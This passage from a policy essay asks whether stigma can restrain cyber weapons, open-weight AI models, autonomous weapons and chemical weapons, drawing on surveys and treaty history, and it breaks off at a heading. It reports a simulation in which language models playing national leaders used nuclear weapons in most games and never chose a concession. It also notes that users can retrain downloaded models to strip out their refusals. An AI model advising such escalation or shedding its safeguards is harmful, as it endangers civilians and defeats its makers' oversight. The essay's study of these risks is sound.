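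Deleting the files proves little, because the people who wrote a program can write it again, and a backup is easy to hide. A country that has destroyed its mines needs a factory to replace them, but a government could recover a deleted attack program as soon as an engineer restored a copy.

In one respect, though, software is easier to destroy than mines. When a company fixes a flaw, every copy of an exploit that relies on it stops working against updated machines, including copies that nobody knew existed. Coruna does not work on the latest iPhone software, and Help Net Security's *Coruna* reports that most of the flaws it used were already years old. But fixes come slowly. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) puts the average wait for a fix to industrial control software at 150 days, and plants can take much longer to install it. Reinhold and Reuter cite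 research in which flaws stayed exploitable for up to nearly seven years. Attackers can also keep the payload and attach it to a new exploit.

### Who did it, and was it wrong?

Defenders often need the same code that attackers use. Lin thinks the most important good use of cyber weapons is to let defenders test their own systems, and a defender who refuses to develop them has no assurance that anyone else will refuse.

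Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) rates 24 military technologies on how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and on how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look very closely when the two versions look alike, and a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used. Technologies with both problems, including cyber weapons, fall into what the paper calls a "dead zone". Governments considered limits on cyber weapons between 1969 and 2020 but agreed on none. Toxic chemicals are also hard to tell from civilian goods, but armies have few other uses for them, so states could accept intrusive inspections. Lasers are widely used, but the paper rates the military ones as easy to recognize, which may help explain why a ban on blinding lasers was possible.

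Their argument is about negotiated limits, but a stigma may not need inspectors. Biotechnology has been in the dead zone since the 1950s, yet governments agreed to ban biological weapons in a treaty without inspections. Lin observes that nearly everyone regards the user of a biological weapon as a villain, whereas the harm in using a cyber weapon is "very much in the eyes of the beholder". Most governments spy on others, think their own spying does good, and object when others spy on them. On this view, the main obstacle to a stigma against software capabilities is the lack of agreement that using them is wrong.

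Even if governments did agree, they would often struggle to prove who had done what. According to Lin, identifying an attacker is hardest when the program is new, the attacker has made no mistakes and the victim needs an answer quickly. It is often much easier in other cases. A victim who finds an intruder in a network usually cannot tell whether the intruder came to spy or to destroy, because the two differ only in the payload, which may not have run yet. These difficulties weaken any stigma that works through reputation or public opinion.

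Unlike a mine, software leaves no characteristic wound for campaigners to photograph. Stuxnet made centrifuges wear out faster while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Triton, a program found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, could disable the equipment that shuts the plant down in an emergency. If it had killed anyone, the injuries would have looked like those from any industrial accident. Someone would have had to use forensic evidence to link the deaths to the program, and then convince the public.

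### Which programs are weapons?

People must be able to recognize an object to stigmatize it. Helene Pleil and colleagues reviewed the literature on cyber arms control and interviewed experts. According to a summary by ESMT Berlin (2024), they list the lack of agreed definitions among the main obstacles to such control, alongside dual use, rapid technical change and weak political will. For the Oxford thesis *Software as a Weapon*, Silomon surveyed military officers, academics and others. Respondents' views differed significantly by background on whether to treat software like a physical object and whether malicious software is a weapon at all.

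Most definitions of a cyber weapon rely on the attacker's intent or the damage. The Tallinn Manual, an influential guide that independent experts wrote for a NATO-accredited center, counts a tool as a cyber weapon if its design, use or intended use could injure people or damage objects. Such definitions work reasonably well after an attack, when investigators know what happened, but they are much less help to an official who must decide whether a company may export a piece of code.

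Reinhold and Reuter tried to give that official a basis for judgment. They list 16 technical features and group them into seven indicators, including how the program spreads, how much control a person has over it, how rare the flaws it exploits are, what damage the payload can do, and what its makers did to prevent accidents. For each feature the official answers yes, no, partially or unknown, and then makes a judgment without calculating a total score.

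Reinhold and Reuter tried the method on three known programs, using only technical facts that an export office could have had in advance. The method classified Stuxnet and Triton, each built for a particular kind of industrial plant, as weapons. Emotet did not qualify, although American authorities ranked it among the most costly and destructive malware they had seen. Its criminal operators spread it as widely as they could, with no particular target. Reinhold and Reuter think NotPetya would presumably fail to qualify for the same reason.

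The three cases are a weak test because they are famous and their likely answers were known beforehand, and the two researchers present them as illustrations. They also concede that their method cannot provide "sharp edges". An export office can demand source code from a company, but nobody can demand it from a foreign intelligence service.

The results would also make an odd basis for a stigma. In this model, precise targeting and careful control help make a program a weapon, but the laws of war encourage both. Campaigners condemned mines because mines injure whoever steps on them. A stigma based on this model would cover Stuxnet, which broke machines at one site, but not NotPetya, which did damage around the world.

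Lin explains that any such list is likely to cause trouble because a tool's effect is distinct from its purpose. A gun has the same effect whether a police officer or a robber uses it. Likewise, a program that disables encryption has the same effect whether the police run it with proper authority on a criminal's computer or a criminal runs it on a government's. A definition based on effects therefore condemns the police along with the criminal. A definition based on purpose avoids this, but nobody can tell a program's purpose from its code. Lin does not extend this worry to information technology as a whole. He compares programming to a medium for expressing thoughts and finds it hard to imagine governing that meaningfully.

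### When a copy is not enough

Having a copy of a program does not always mean being able to use it, because developers can build code to resist reuse. The makers of Gauss, a piece of spyware, encrypted part of it with a key derived from the settings of the target machine, so anyone who found it elsewhere could not read that part. The part of a program that breaks in can delete itself after delivering the payload. Stuxnet reached computers in several countries but did damage only at the Natanz enrichment plant, because it checked for that plant's equipment first. A government that has finished with an exploit can also report the flaw so that others can fix it.

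These measures work only if the developer makes the effort, and they do not hide the idea behind the software. Few engineers thought a program could get into an isolated network on a USB stick until Stuxnet did.

Skill is another barrier. More than 40 states have publicly set up some kind of military cyber command, and Smeets argues that few people appreciate how much time and money an effective one takes. It needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organization. He puts people first, including linguists, lawyers and analysts who understand the target, as well as programmers. Stuxnet's makers rehearsed on equipment at Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex. But Smeets was writing in 2022, and AI agents can now do much of the programming that used to take a team. Google's researchers suspected that a language model had written some of the comments in the theft software that Coruna's Chinese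 users installed. Detailed knowledge of a particular plant or ministry is probably still scarce, so the barrier has fallen furthest for crude attacks on large numbers of people.

Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are the extreme case of software that can be copied. An exploit works only on certain systems and stops working as companies fix the flaw it uses, but a downloaded model keeps working and its maker cannot withdraw it. The same model might help one person learn chemistry and another plan an attack, and a user with some skill can retrain it to remove the refusals its maker built in. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI harder to control on most of them. The ratings are one author's judgment, but nobody disputes that people can copy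 and modify model weights.

Computing power is the main thing that copying a model does not supply. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware, and training one takes far more. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that outsiders have some chance of noticing a cluster of thousands of advanced chips, because it is a physical installation that uses a lot of electricity. He adds that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". More efficient methods may also let later developers reach the same ability with less computing and stay below the monitors' threshold. A stigma against releasing dangerous models would therefore have to influence the few organizations able to train them before those organizations publish the weights.

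### When one user is enough

The effect of having many holders of a capability depends on how the harm adds up. Suppose that *n* people or governments hold it, and that each independently uses it in a given year with probability *p*. The chance that nobody uses it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one use is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a stigma halves *p*, say from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it halves the chance of at least one use when there is only one holder, but barely changes it when *n* is large enough. The same pattern holds for other starting values of *p*.

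| Holders | Chance of at least one use, before → after stigma | Expected number of users, before → after stigma |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% → 4.9% | 0.1 → 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% → 99.3% | 10 → 5 |

With ten holders, the stigma cuts the chance of any use roughly in half. With a thousand, somebody will almost certainly use the capability with or without the stigma. If *n* is the number of holders and *p* is the chance that each one uses the capability, then when *p* is small, the chance of at least one use is close to 1 − *e*^(−*np*), so it depends only on *np*. To make a thousand holders as safe as ten, a stigma would have to cut *p* a hundredfold, to about 0.01 percent. A stigma is unlikely to do that across a thousand holders of very different kinds.

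But the expected number of users halves in both rows, so stigma can still reduce the many harms that grow with the number of users. If each government that buys spyware hacks a few dozen journalists, half as many governments means roughly half as many hacked journalists. Stigma helps very little when one user is enough to cause the harm, as with a self-spreading program that could shut down hospitals around the world after a single release. In that case, it would only cut the chance of a release from 99.996 percent to 99.3 percent.

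Stigma may also stop respectable governments entirely but have no effect on a criminal gang, much as the landmine stigma had little effect on armed groups that make their own mines. Even if half of the thousand holders give up the capability completely and the other half carry on as before, the chance of at least one use is still 99.3 percent.

The weakest assumption is that holders choose independently. They watch each other, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* warns that when one state breaks an arms agreement, others often follow. If imitation starts only after a first use, it doesn't change the chance of at least one use, but it raises the number of users. If every two users inspire one more on average, the ten expected users among a thousand holders become about twenty. A stigma that halves both the chance that a holder uses the capability unprompted and the tendency to copy would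 cut that total by two-thirds, to fewer than seven. So imitation makes a first breach more harmful, and it also gives people more reason to condemn the breach loudly. Holders may also act together because they face the same war or follow the same leader. If all thousand always did whatever one government did, the chance of any use would be only 1 percent, but all thousand would then use the capability at once.

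### Six things a stigma can attach to

The Stimson Center favors regulating behavior and outcomes over regulating technologies, partly because definitions of the technology keep shifting. Campaigners who want to stigmatize software have the same decision to make about what exactly should be shameful. There are six main candidates:

- An object, when merely owning the thing is shameful, as with mines. This is the easiest stigma to explain and requires no evidence about motives. It does require a definition that separates the thing from its harmless relatives, which most software lacks.
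- A purpose, when the same item is acceptable for one aim and disgraceful for another. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion works this way, since it bans toxic chemicals by intended use. Rewriting the code does not get around such a rule, but accusers need evidence of what the owner meant to do.
- An act, such as releasing a destructive program that spreads without limit. It does not matter who else has a copy, though somebody has to find out who did it.
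- A target, such as a hospital or a journalist's phone. People who cannot agree on what a cyber weapon is may still agree that nobody should attack a hospital with one. Protected computers could carry a digital tag, like a red cross on a roof, but armies could put the tag on their own machines, and a program that looked for it might give itself away.
- A seller. Companies have names, employees and bank accounts, so others can refuse to deal with them. Copies do escape a seller's control, as Coruna's did. But because exploits wear out as companies fix flaws, customers who want to keep spying on up-to-date phones have to keep coming back for new ones.
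- A missing safeguard, when the disgrace lies in building or releasing something without a precaution, such as human approval before a weapon fires or safety tests before a model's release. A stigma of this kind leaves useful software alone and gives its makers something definite to do. It works best on whoever builds or releases the software, because a person who has a copy can often take the safeguard out.

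## Do people recoil from software weapons?

A campaign against software weapons has no wounds to photograph, so it matters whether ordinary people already feel an aversion it can build on. Political scientists have looked for this aversion with survey experiments, in which they describe an imaginary attack to many people, randomly vary the details, and measure how approval changes.

### How Americans rank weapons

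Allison and colleagues included cyber attacks in an experiment alongside nuclear, biological, chemical, cluster and conventional weapons. In January 2023 they gave 1,046 American adults a story in which Japan was in conflict with China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea. In the story, the US military was considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian factory that built weapons for warships.

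Each person read a short description of each kind of weapon, then judged ten pairs of possible strikes. Four features of every strike varied at random: the country, the weapon, the chance of destroying the factory (65 or 95 percent) and the number of people killed ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). People rated each strike on a five-point scale from strong disapproval to strong approval, then said which of the two they would choose. Because the features varied independently, the nuclear strikes were on average no deadlier than the cyber strikes and no more likely to succeed. Any difference in approval between nuclear and cyber strikes therefore comes from the kind of weapon and whatever people associate with it.

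Cyber attacks were the most favored, followed in order by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. The table compares approval of each weapon with approval of a conventional strike that was equally deadly and equally likely to succeed, and gives the difference in points on the five-point scale. Each figure in the last column is the sum of two estimates that Allison and colleagues report separately.

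| Weapon | All strikes | Strikes that kill "some" people | Strikes that kill "a massive amount" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | +0.06 | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Cluster | −0.24 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Chemical | −0.73 | −0.83 | −0.59 |
| Biological | −0.76 | −0.90 | −0.57 |
| Nuclear | −0.91 | −1.11 | −0.70 |

Cyber was the only weapon that people preferred to conventional arms. The preference was clear when they had to choose between two strikes, but cyber's small overall lead in approval could be due to chance. On average, people neither approved nor disapproved of cyber and conventional strikes, and somewhat disapproved of nuclear ones.

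Cyber's lead seems to depend on the idea that such attacks are nearly bloodless. It was largest when a strike killed only some people and vanished when the strike killed many. That drop is only suggestive, because it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Nuclear weapons lost more than a full point even in the least deadly strikes, roughly as Tannenwald's account of a taboo on a whole class of weapon would predict, but the "cyber" label carried no such penalty.

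Among respondents surveyed by Allison and colleagues, replacing a conventional weapon with a nuclear one lowered approval of a strike by 0.91 points, while raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered it by 0.57. Raising the chance of success from 65 to 95 percent increased approval by only 0.18. When a nuclear strike was likely to work and a non-nuclear one had more moderate odds, respondents chose the non-nuclear strike 76 percent of the time. Allison and colleagues nevertheless call the number of deaths the main influence on support, and more respondents said that casualties were very important to their choices (71 percent) than said so of the weapon (58 percent).

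Another common measure of effect size divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual answers. By that measure, weapons of mass destruction were more than 0.5 below cyber and conventional weapons, a medium to large gap. Nuclear weapons were only 0.12 to 0.14 below chemical and biological ones. Cluster munitions were about 0.2 below conventional weapons, a small gap.

Fewer than a third of these Americans strongly supported banning cluster munitions, while more than two-thirds strongly supported bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Strong support was this low even though cluster munitions had been the subject of a long campaign and a treaty, and leave wounds that can be photographed. The United States never joined the treaty, which may explain some of the difference. A campaign to stigmatize a kind of software would probably start from a weaker position.

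Fear of retaliation does not explain the ranking very well. About 87 percent of respondents expected a significant counterattack after a conventional strike, and almost the same share expected one after a chemical strike. Respondents thought cluster munitions were the most likely to provoke a counterattack, yet disliked them only mildly. But Allison and colleagues did not ask how bad the counterattack would be, and someone might expect one after any strike but fear one after a nuclear strike far more.

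The study has other limits. Its respondents were volunteers from an online panel, matched to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, rather than a random sample of Americans. Allison and colleagues expect similar results elsewhere, because earlier surveys in countries such as Britain, India and Japan found views on the use of weapons similar to Americans', but did not test this. Respondents also read calm, complete descriptions of each strike, while news of a real war is partial and emotional.

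For software, the most important limitation is that respondents only imagined their own country attacking an arms factory to help an ally. They weren't asked about attacks on hospitals or power grids, or about being attacked themselves. People who lived through the 2015 cyber attack on Ukraine's power grid, which left more than 230,000 people without electricity in freezing weather, might rank cyber weapons differently. Allison and colleagues suspect that the public knows little about such cases and that a lethal attack could change opinions.

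They conclude that the future of cyber arms control looks "particularly bleak". That seems right for a stigma against the weapon itself, since these Americans saw nothing disgraceful in cyber weapons. The experiment gives much less evidence about a stigma against attacking particular targets. People disliked deaths whatever the weapon, and cyber's advantage shrank as deaths rose, so they might well condemn software that killed hospital patients.

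### When restraint costs something

Even the strong aversion to nuclear weapons in this experiment has weakened in others. In the surveys behind *Atomic Aversion*, Americans were much more willing to use a nuclear weapon when it was more likely than a conventional one to destroy an important target. The enemy in that scenario was an al Qaeda affiliate that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

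Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* gave respondents an even stronger reason to abandon restraint. In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino showed a representative sample of Americans an invented news story in which Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, with about 20,000 American soldiers expected to die, or try to end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 60 percent of Americans would approve of killing two million Iranian civilians, or 100 for each American soldier, to avoid the invasion, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

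People may support an attack they would not have chosen, however. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that people preferred a ground offensive to the strike that killed two million, but preferred air strikes that killed 100,000, whether nuclear or conventional. Yet at least 59 percent said they would support the president's decision to attack even if they would have chosen differently. A leader who breaks a norm has little to fear from people who would rather the norm had held but will support the leader anyway.

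The experiments may disagree less than they seem to. In Allison and colleagues' experiment, respondents were shown several other ways to destroy the factory, no American soldiers would die if the strike failed, and the enemy had nuclear weapons. In the Iranian story, the alternative to the bomb was a bloody invasion, and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. People seem to shun nuclear weapons when they give up little by doing so, but many stop when avoiding them would mean losing American lives. Allison and colleagues accept that effectiveness might matter more after an attack on the United States itself. Goddard and Larkin call the evidence from nuclear surveys impressive but contested, and consider the theory behind it weak.

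Sagan and Valentino's work also shows that a simple poll can mislead badly. In 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan, and by 2015 only 46 percent thought it had been right. This decline does not establish that a taboo had developed, because the polls did not make respondents choose between the bomb and an invasion.

### Machines that choose their own targets

Polls on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, have the same weakness. The figure campaigners have quoted most comes from an Ipsos survey in 26 countries in December 2018, in which 61 percent of respondents opposed using such weapons and 22 percent supported it (Human Rights Watch, 2019). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated, paid for the poll. Opposition extends to people who know about war. *How Do Americans Feel About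 Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) found that it was higher among American military personnel, veterans and their families than among the general public, and highest among troops on active duty.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz suspected that such polls partly measured a dislike of weapons in general. In an experiment published in 2016, he told some respondents that autonomous weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives, and much of the opposition disappeared. Charli Carpenter, who had run the 2013 survey, objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), on the blog Duck of Minerva, that Horowitz had tested only conditions that favored the weapons, and not her respondents' worries about civilian deaths, malfunctioning robots and wars becoming more likely. Horowitz replied on the same blog, in *Building Social Science Knowledge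 on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that his study was not biased and that open-ended questions produce unstable answers because many people have no settled opinion. The experiment showed that opposition can fall, but Carpenter was right that it could not show how far opposition might rise.

A later experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested what would reduce aversion to autonomous weapons. Its 999 American respondents read about a UN-mandated counterinsurgency operation in which a commander could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Most were initially averse to the autonomous drone, but support shifted quickly and significantly toward it when the story gave it even a slightly lower risk of misidentifying its target. Stating that military officers would answer for any civilian deaths made no detectable difference. The experiment found only limited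 evidence that people opposed the weapons because they thought it undignified for a machine to kill a human.

The same pattern seems to hold outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment in which people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about the risk of error. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

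If people object to autonomous weapons mainly because they expect mistakes, the stigma may not last. A manufacturer with good test results can answer that objection, and *Algorithmic Aversion?* warns that the public might even come to demand the weapons. An objection to letting any machine decide to kill would still apply if the weapons became more reliable, but the experiments found less of it.

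The broadest recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate." The uses ranged from analyzing satellite images and recommending evacuation routes to picking targets for air strikes and, at the far end, running a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

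Support fell as the uses became more lethal and as people had less control over them. The system that killed without human intervention had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The 2018 poll asked about the weapons in general, while the 2026 survey described a defensive system on a battlefield, which sounds milder, so the results do not show that opposition has softened. Jungherr and colleagues expect that principled objections would matter more for an offensive system.

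The best predictor of support for military AI, by far, was whether a person thought AI was good for society. Each extra point of belief in its benefits went with 0.45 points more support, while a greater willingness to use military force went with 0.17 points more. The moral view that machines should never decide about life and death barely predicted support for military AI as a whole. It did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system, but only about a quarter as strongly as belief in AI's benefits predicted support. Oddly, people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they expected rival countries to have it anyway. The survey recorded opinions at one moment, so it cannot show what caused them, and it left out Ukraine, Russia, Israel and other countries where these weapons matter most.

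A campaign to stigmatize lethal force without a person in charge could still appeal to public unease in all nine countries. Stigmatizing military software in general would lack that appeal, because most people seem to judge such software much as they judge the AI they already use.

### Does public feeling reach the people who decide?

There is some evidence that public opinion influences decisions about weapons and war. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which British members of parliament changed their views on foreign policy after seeing opinion data, and others in which public opposition made military officers warier of recommending force. In another study, public preferences affected policymakers' willingness to support nuclear use. These are reactions to hypothetical cases, but they are consistent with events in 1953, when public hostility to nuclear weapons preoccupied Eisenhower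 and Dulles. Public opinion also has a small role in law. The Martens Clause, which appears in the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions, refers to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite polls as evidence of what that conscience requires.

Sagan and Valentino think public opinion is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president who is considering nuclear weapons during a serious war. Opinion can also follow leaders instead of restraining them. When the Biden administration sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, a plurality of Democrats came to support the decision and a majority of Republicans opposed it, which looks more like party loyalty than a judgment about the weapon.

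Feelings can also change, as they did about landmines, and Allison and colleagues note that newer weapons have not yet faced the sustained campaigning that made others abhorrent. The surveys measure feelings before such campaigning. They suggest that campaigners against cyber weapons would have to create most of the revulsion themselves. Campaigners against autonomous weapons could build on some existing revulsion, but could lose it if the weapons proved accurate.

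A leader's own revulsion may restrain a government even when the public knows nothing, but that depends on people making the decision. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models' written reasoning mostly treated nuclear use as a practical tool, without horror, and no model chose any of the eight possible concessions. The models did show some restraint. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and tried to confine its strikes to military targets when it did. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because the simulation's random accidents had escalated a lesser choice. Payne suggests that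 the models may lack the fear that restrains people, or may have absorbed Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable. The states were fictional, the game had winners, one of the two leaders was written as a risk-taker, and no human players faced the same crises for comparison, so the 95 percent is a poor forecast of what an AI adviser would recommend in a real crisis. The study is still good evidence that a model can learn a great deal from human writing about war without acquiring the human taboo. A government that relied on such a model could not assume that it would advise against an attack where a human official might.

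## What does the ban on chemical weapons show about dual-use capabilities?

The Americans in Allison and colleagues' survey disliked chemical strikes almost as much as nuclear ones, but saw nothing disgraceful in cyber attacks. Yet chemical weapons, like software, are made from material with widespread harmless uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and manufacturers use it and other poisonous chemicals by the ton to make plastics, medicines and pesticides. Governments therefore had to stigmatize the weapon while leaving the substance in ordinary use. They have worked at this since 1899, and no other arms ban comes as close to what campaigners would need for software.

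### A ban older than the weapon

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments promised not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had built one yet, and Price and Tannenwald think the delegates agreed largely because they did not expect the promise to matter. The American delegation refused to join, and one of its members noticed a tendency to "attach odium" to the refusal. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) takes this remark as an early sign of a norm.

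The Hague promise failed its first test in April 1915, when the German army released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, in Belgium, and let the wind carry it into Allied trenches. Britain and France soon used gas too. Germany's defenders argued that gas was no crueler than blowing men apart with howitzers. They could also say that the cylinders did not technically break the promise, which covered only projectiles. Any ban on a particular device has this weakness, since engineers can usually build a different one.

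The norm recovered partly because the people who made gas exaggerated how deadly it was. After the war, chemical companies wanted tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid being closed, so both described the horrors of the next gas war. In March 1921, the *New York Times* ran a headline, based on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, about a poison said to kill anyone touched by three drops. Opponents of gas repeated the same stories. By 1926, when the US Senate was considering a treaty, the president of the American Chemical Society was blaming public feeling against gas on hysteria and propaganda.

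At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like high explosives and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of noncombatants. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, pushed through an absolute ban on first use instead. According to Price and Tannenwald, the other delegates went along because they thought the ban merely repeated the Hague promise and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but diplomats reused its clause on gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which was the main rule against chemical weapons for almost seventy years. Most governments joined with a reservation that let them use gas if an enemy used it first, and the protocol let all of them keep making and storing it.

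So each agreement drew authority from an earlier one, even though states had broken the first for most of a world war. Non-use itself later became an argument against chemical weapons. At a 1990 Senate hearing on Iraq, speakers reasoned that gas must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used it. They meant on the battlefield, since the Nazis murdered millions of people in gas chambers. Price remarks that nobody at the hearing knew why Germany had held back.

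The norm also protected some people better than others. When Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, Italians argued that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". Other governments ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China, while the mere suggestion of gas use in the Spanish Civil War prompted a warning from British diplomats. Price sees the taboo as partly a way for powerful states to mark themselves as civilized. Arab governments later asked why they should give up chemical weapons while Israel kept a nuclear arsenal. States with large cyber arsenals can expect a similar question when they condemn other people's software.

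### Did armies want gas?

When war broke out in 1939, Britain and Germany renewed their promises not to use gas first. Fear of retaliation and moral opposition are two explanations for why they kept those promises. Two others matter more for software because they concern how much soldiers wanted the weapon.

*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) compares three kinds of warfare that governments had condemned as inhumane between the wars: poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships, and the bombing of non-military targets. In 1939 governments wanted to keep limits on all three, but only the limit on gas lasted. If stigma had been enough, the other two limits should have lasted as well.

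Legro attributes the difference to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about how to win wars. The Royal Air Force believed in bombing, and after German planes accidentally bombed London in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin. Few officers in either country believed in gas. British officers remembered it as a nuisance that had brought civilian chemists into military affairs, and German officers wanted fast advances, which gas would slow.

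Commanders played down incidents that could have started a gas war. When Polish troops killed several Germans with mustard gas at a bridge in 1939, the German command assumed that Poland's leaders had not ordered it. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The raid killed about a thousand civilians as well as soldiers, many of them through contaminated water and air. The Allies censored the medical reports and did not use the disaster as an excuse to retaliate.

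Price and Tannenwald would reply that officers neglected gas partly because it was disreputable, and Price cites a postwar study by German specialists that partly attributes this neglect to international law. The two explanations are hard to separate. Still, Legro's comparison is discouraging for software, because few officers supported gas, while a military cyber command exists to use code. Its officers probably have more in common with the bomber commanders than with the artillerymen whom the British Army left in charge of gas.

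The other explanation is that gas is a poor weapon. ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), an essay on a military history blog, argues that the best armies rely on concealment and rapid movement, and gas slows the side that uses it. A mask and suit costing roughly $500 can protect a soldier from gas, but nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. A cult's sarin attack in 1995 killed only 12 people, even in the crowded Tokyo subway. On this view, Iraq and Syria used gas because their armies could not fight the modern way. Erath's *Time To Fund the OPCW* (2026) also reports a general view that chemical weapons have little military use, although they have killed thousands of people since 1993.

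This argument is weaker for the Pacific. By the essay's own account, gas still works against static enemies, and Japanese soldiers in caves were static. American troops used flamethrowers on them instead. By the essay's reasoning, a modern army would beat such an enemy without gas. Military planners at the time were less dismissive of gas, and British officers who had tested gas sprays in December 1939 called them "a potential weapon of great value".

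*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* draws on a 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. It reports that up to 91 percent supported using chemical weapons against Japan. This included 67 percent of all the soldiers who wanted to use them only in retaliation and 24 percent who would have used them first. The majority's position was close to what the Geneva Protocol allowed in practice, so the survey suggests that most soldiers accepted the rule without feeling much horror at the weapon.

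If gas was of little use to strong armies, the ban is a weak precedent for software. The governments that did most to condemn gas had good alternatives to it, but those best placed to condemn cyber weapons often gain the most from them.

### When does chlorine become a weapon?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, forbids its members to make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, even in retaliation. Its drafters could not define chemical weapons simply by listing poisons, because banning every poison on the list would have shut down waterworks and factories, and chemists could have invented poisons that were not on it.

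The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with dual-use chemicals through its general-purpose criterion. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack, and law enforcement. The convention therefore lets police use tear gas to control a riot but bars armies from using it as a method of warfare.

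The ban allows a town's waterworks to store tons of chlorine. If an air force sets aside one of the cylinders to drop on a rebel neighborhood, that cylinder is already a chemical weapon, although the gas is the same. Inspectors cannot see intentions, but the ban's rule about quantities lets them ask why a waterworks has far more chlorine than its customers need, or why a helicopter squadron has any.

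The criterion also covers poisons that are not on the convention's lists. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent. The agent was not listed at the time, but it still counted as a chemical weapon. Members added Novichok agents to the lists the following year.

Those lists, called schedules, tell governments what to declare and inspectors where to look.

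| List | What it contains | Example | Peaceful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with little or no use except as weapons | Sarin | Small amounts for research and testing protective gear |
| Schedule 2 | Risky chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes |
| Schedule 3 | Risky chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Chloropicrin | Killing pests in soil |
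| None | Everything else | Chlorine | Treating water |

Chlorine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, so governments do not have to account for their stocks of it. The treaty restricts it only by purpose, allowing its use to treat water but banning its use as a weapon.

### Who checks?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the system. Members declare their weapons and the relevant parts of their chemical industry, and OPCW inspectors check the declarations. The inspectors watched members destroy every declared stockpile, ending with the last American munitions in 2023. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, although no government did so in the convention's first 25 years.

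Verification of the chemical weapons ban depends on honest declarations. Syria joined the ban in 2013, and the OPCW later confirmed that Syria had destroyed the weapons it declared. In August 2026, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Bashar al-Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The government that took over when Assad fell in December 2024 had cooperated. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) calls this the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Files would be even easier to hide than these bombs, which went undeclared for more than a decade.

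Investigators have done better after attacks. According to Lütkefend and Schneider's *Methodology* (2020), teams from the United Nations and the OPCW can interview victims and collect hospital and autopsy records, soil and tissue samples, and pieces of munitions. Governments have argued mostly over whether the teams may name the attacker. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint body that could name attackers, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The next year, OPCW members voted to give the organization its own team for identifying attackers.

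### Counting the attacks in Syria

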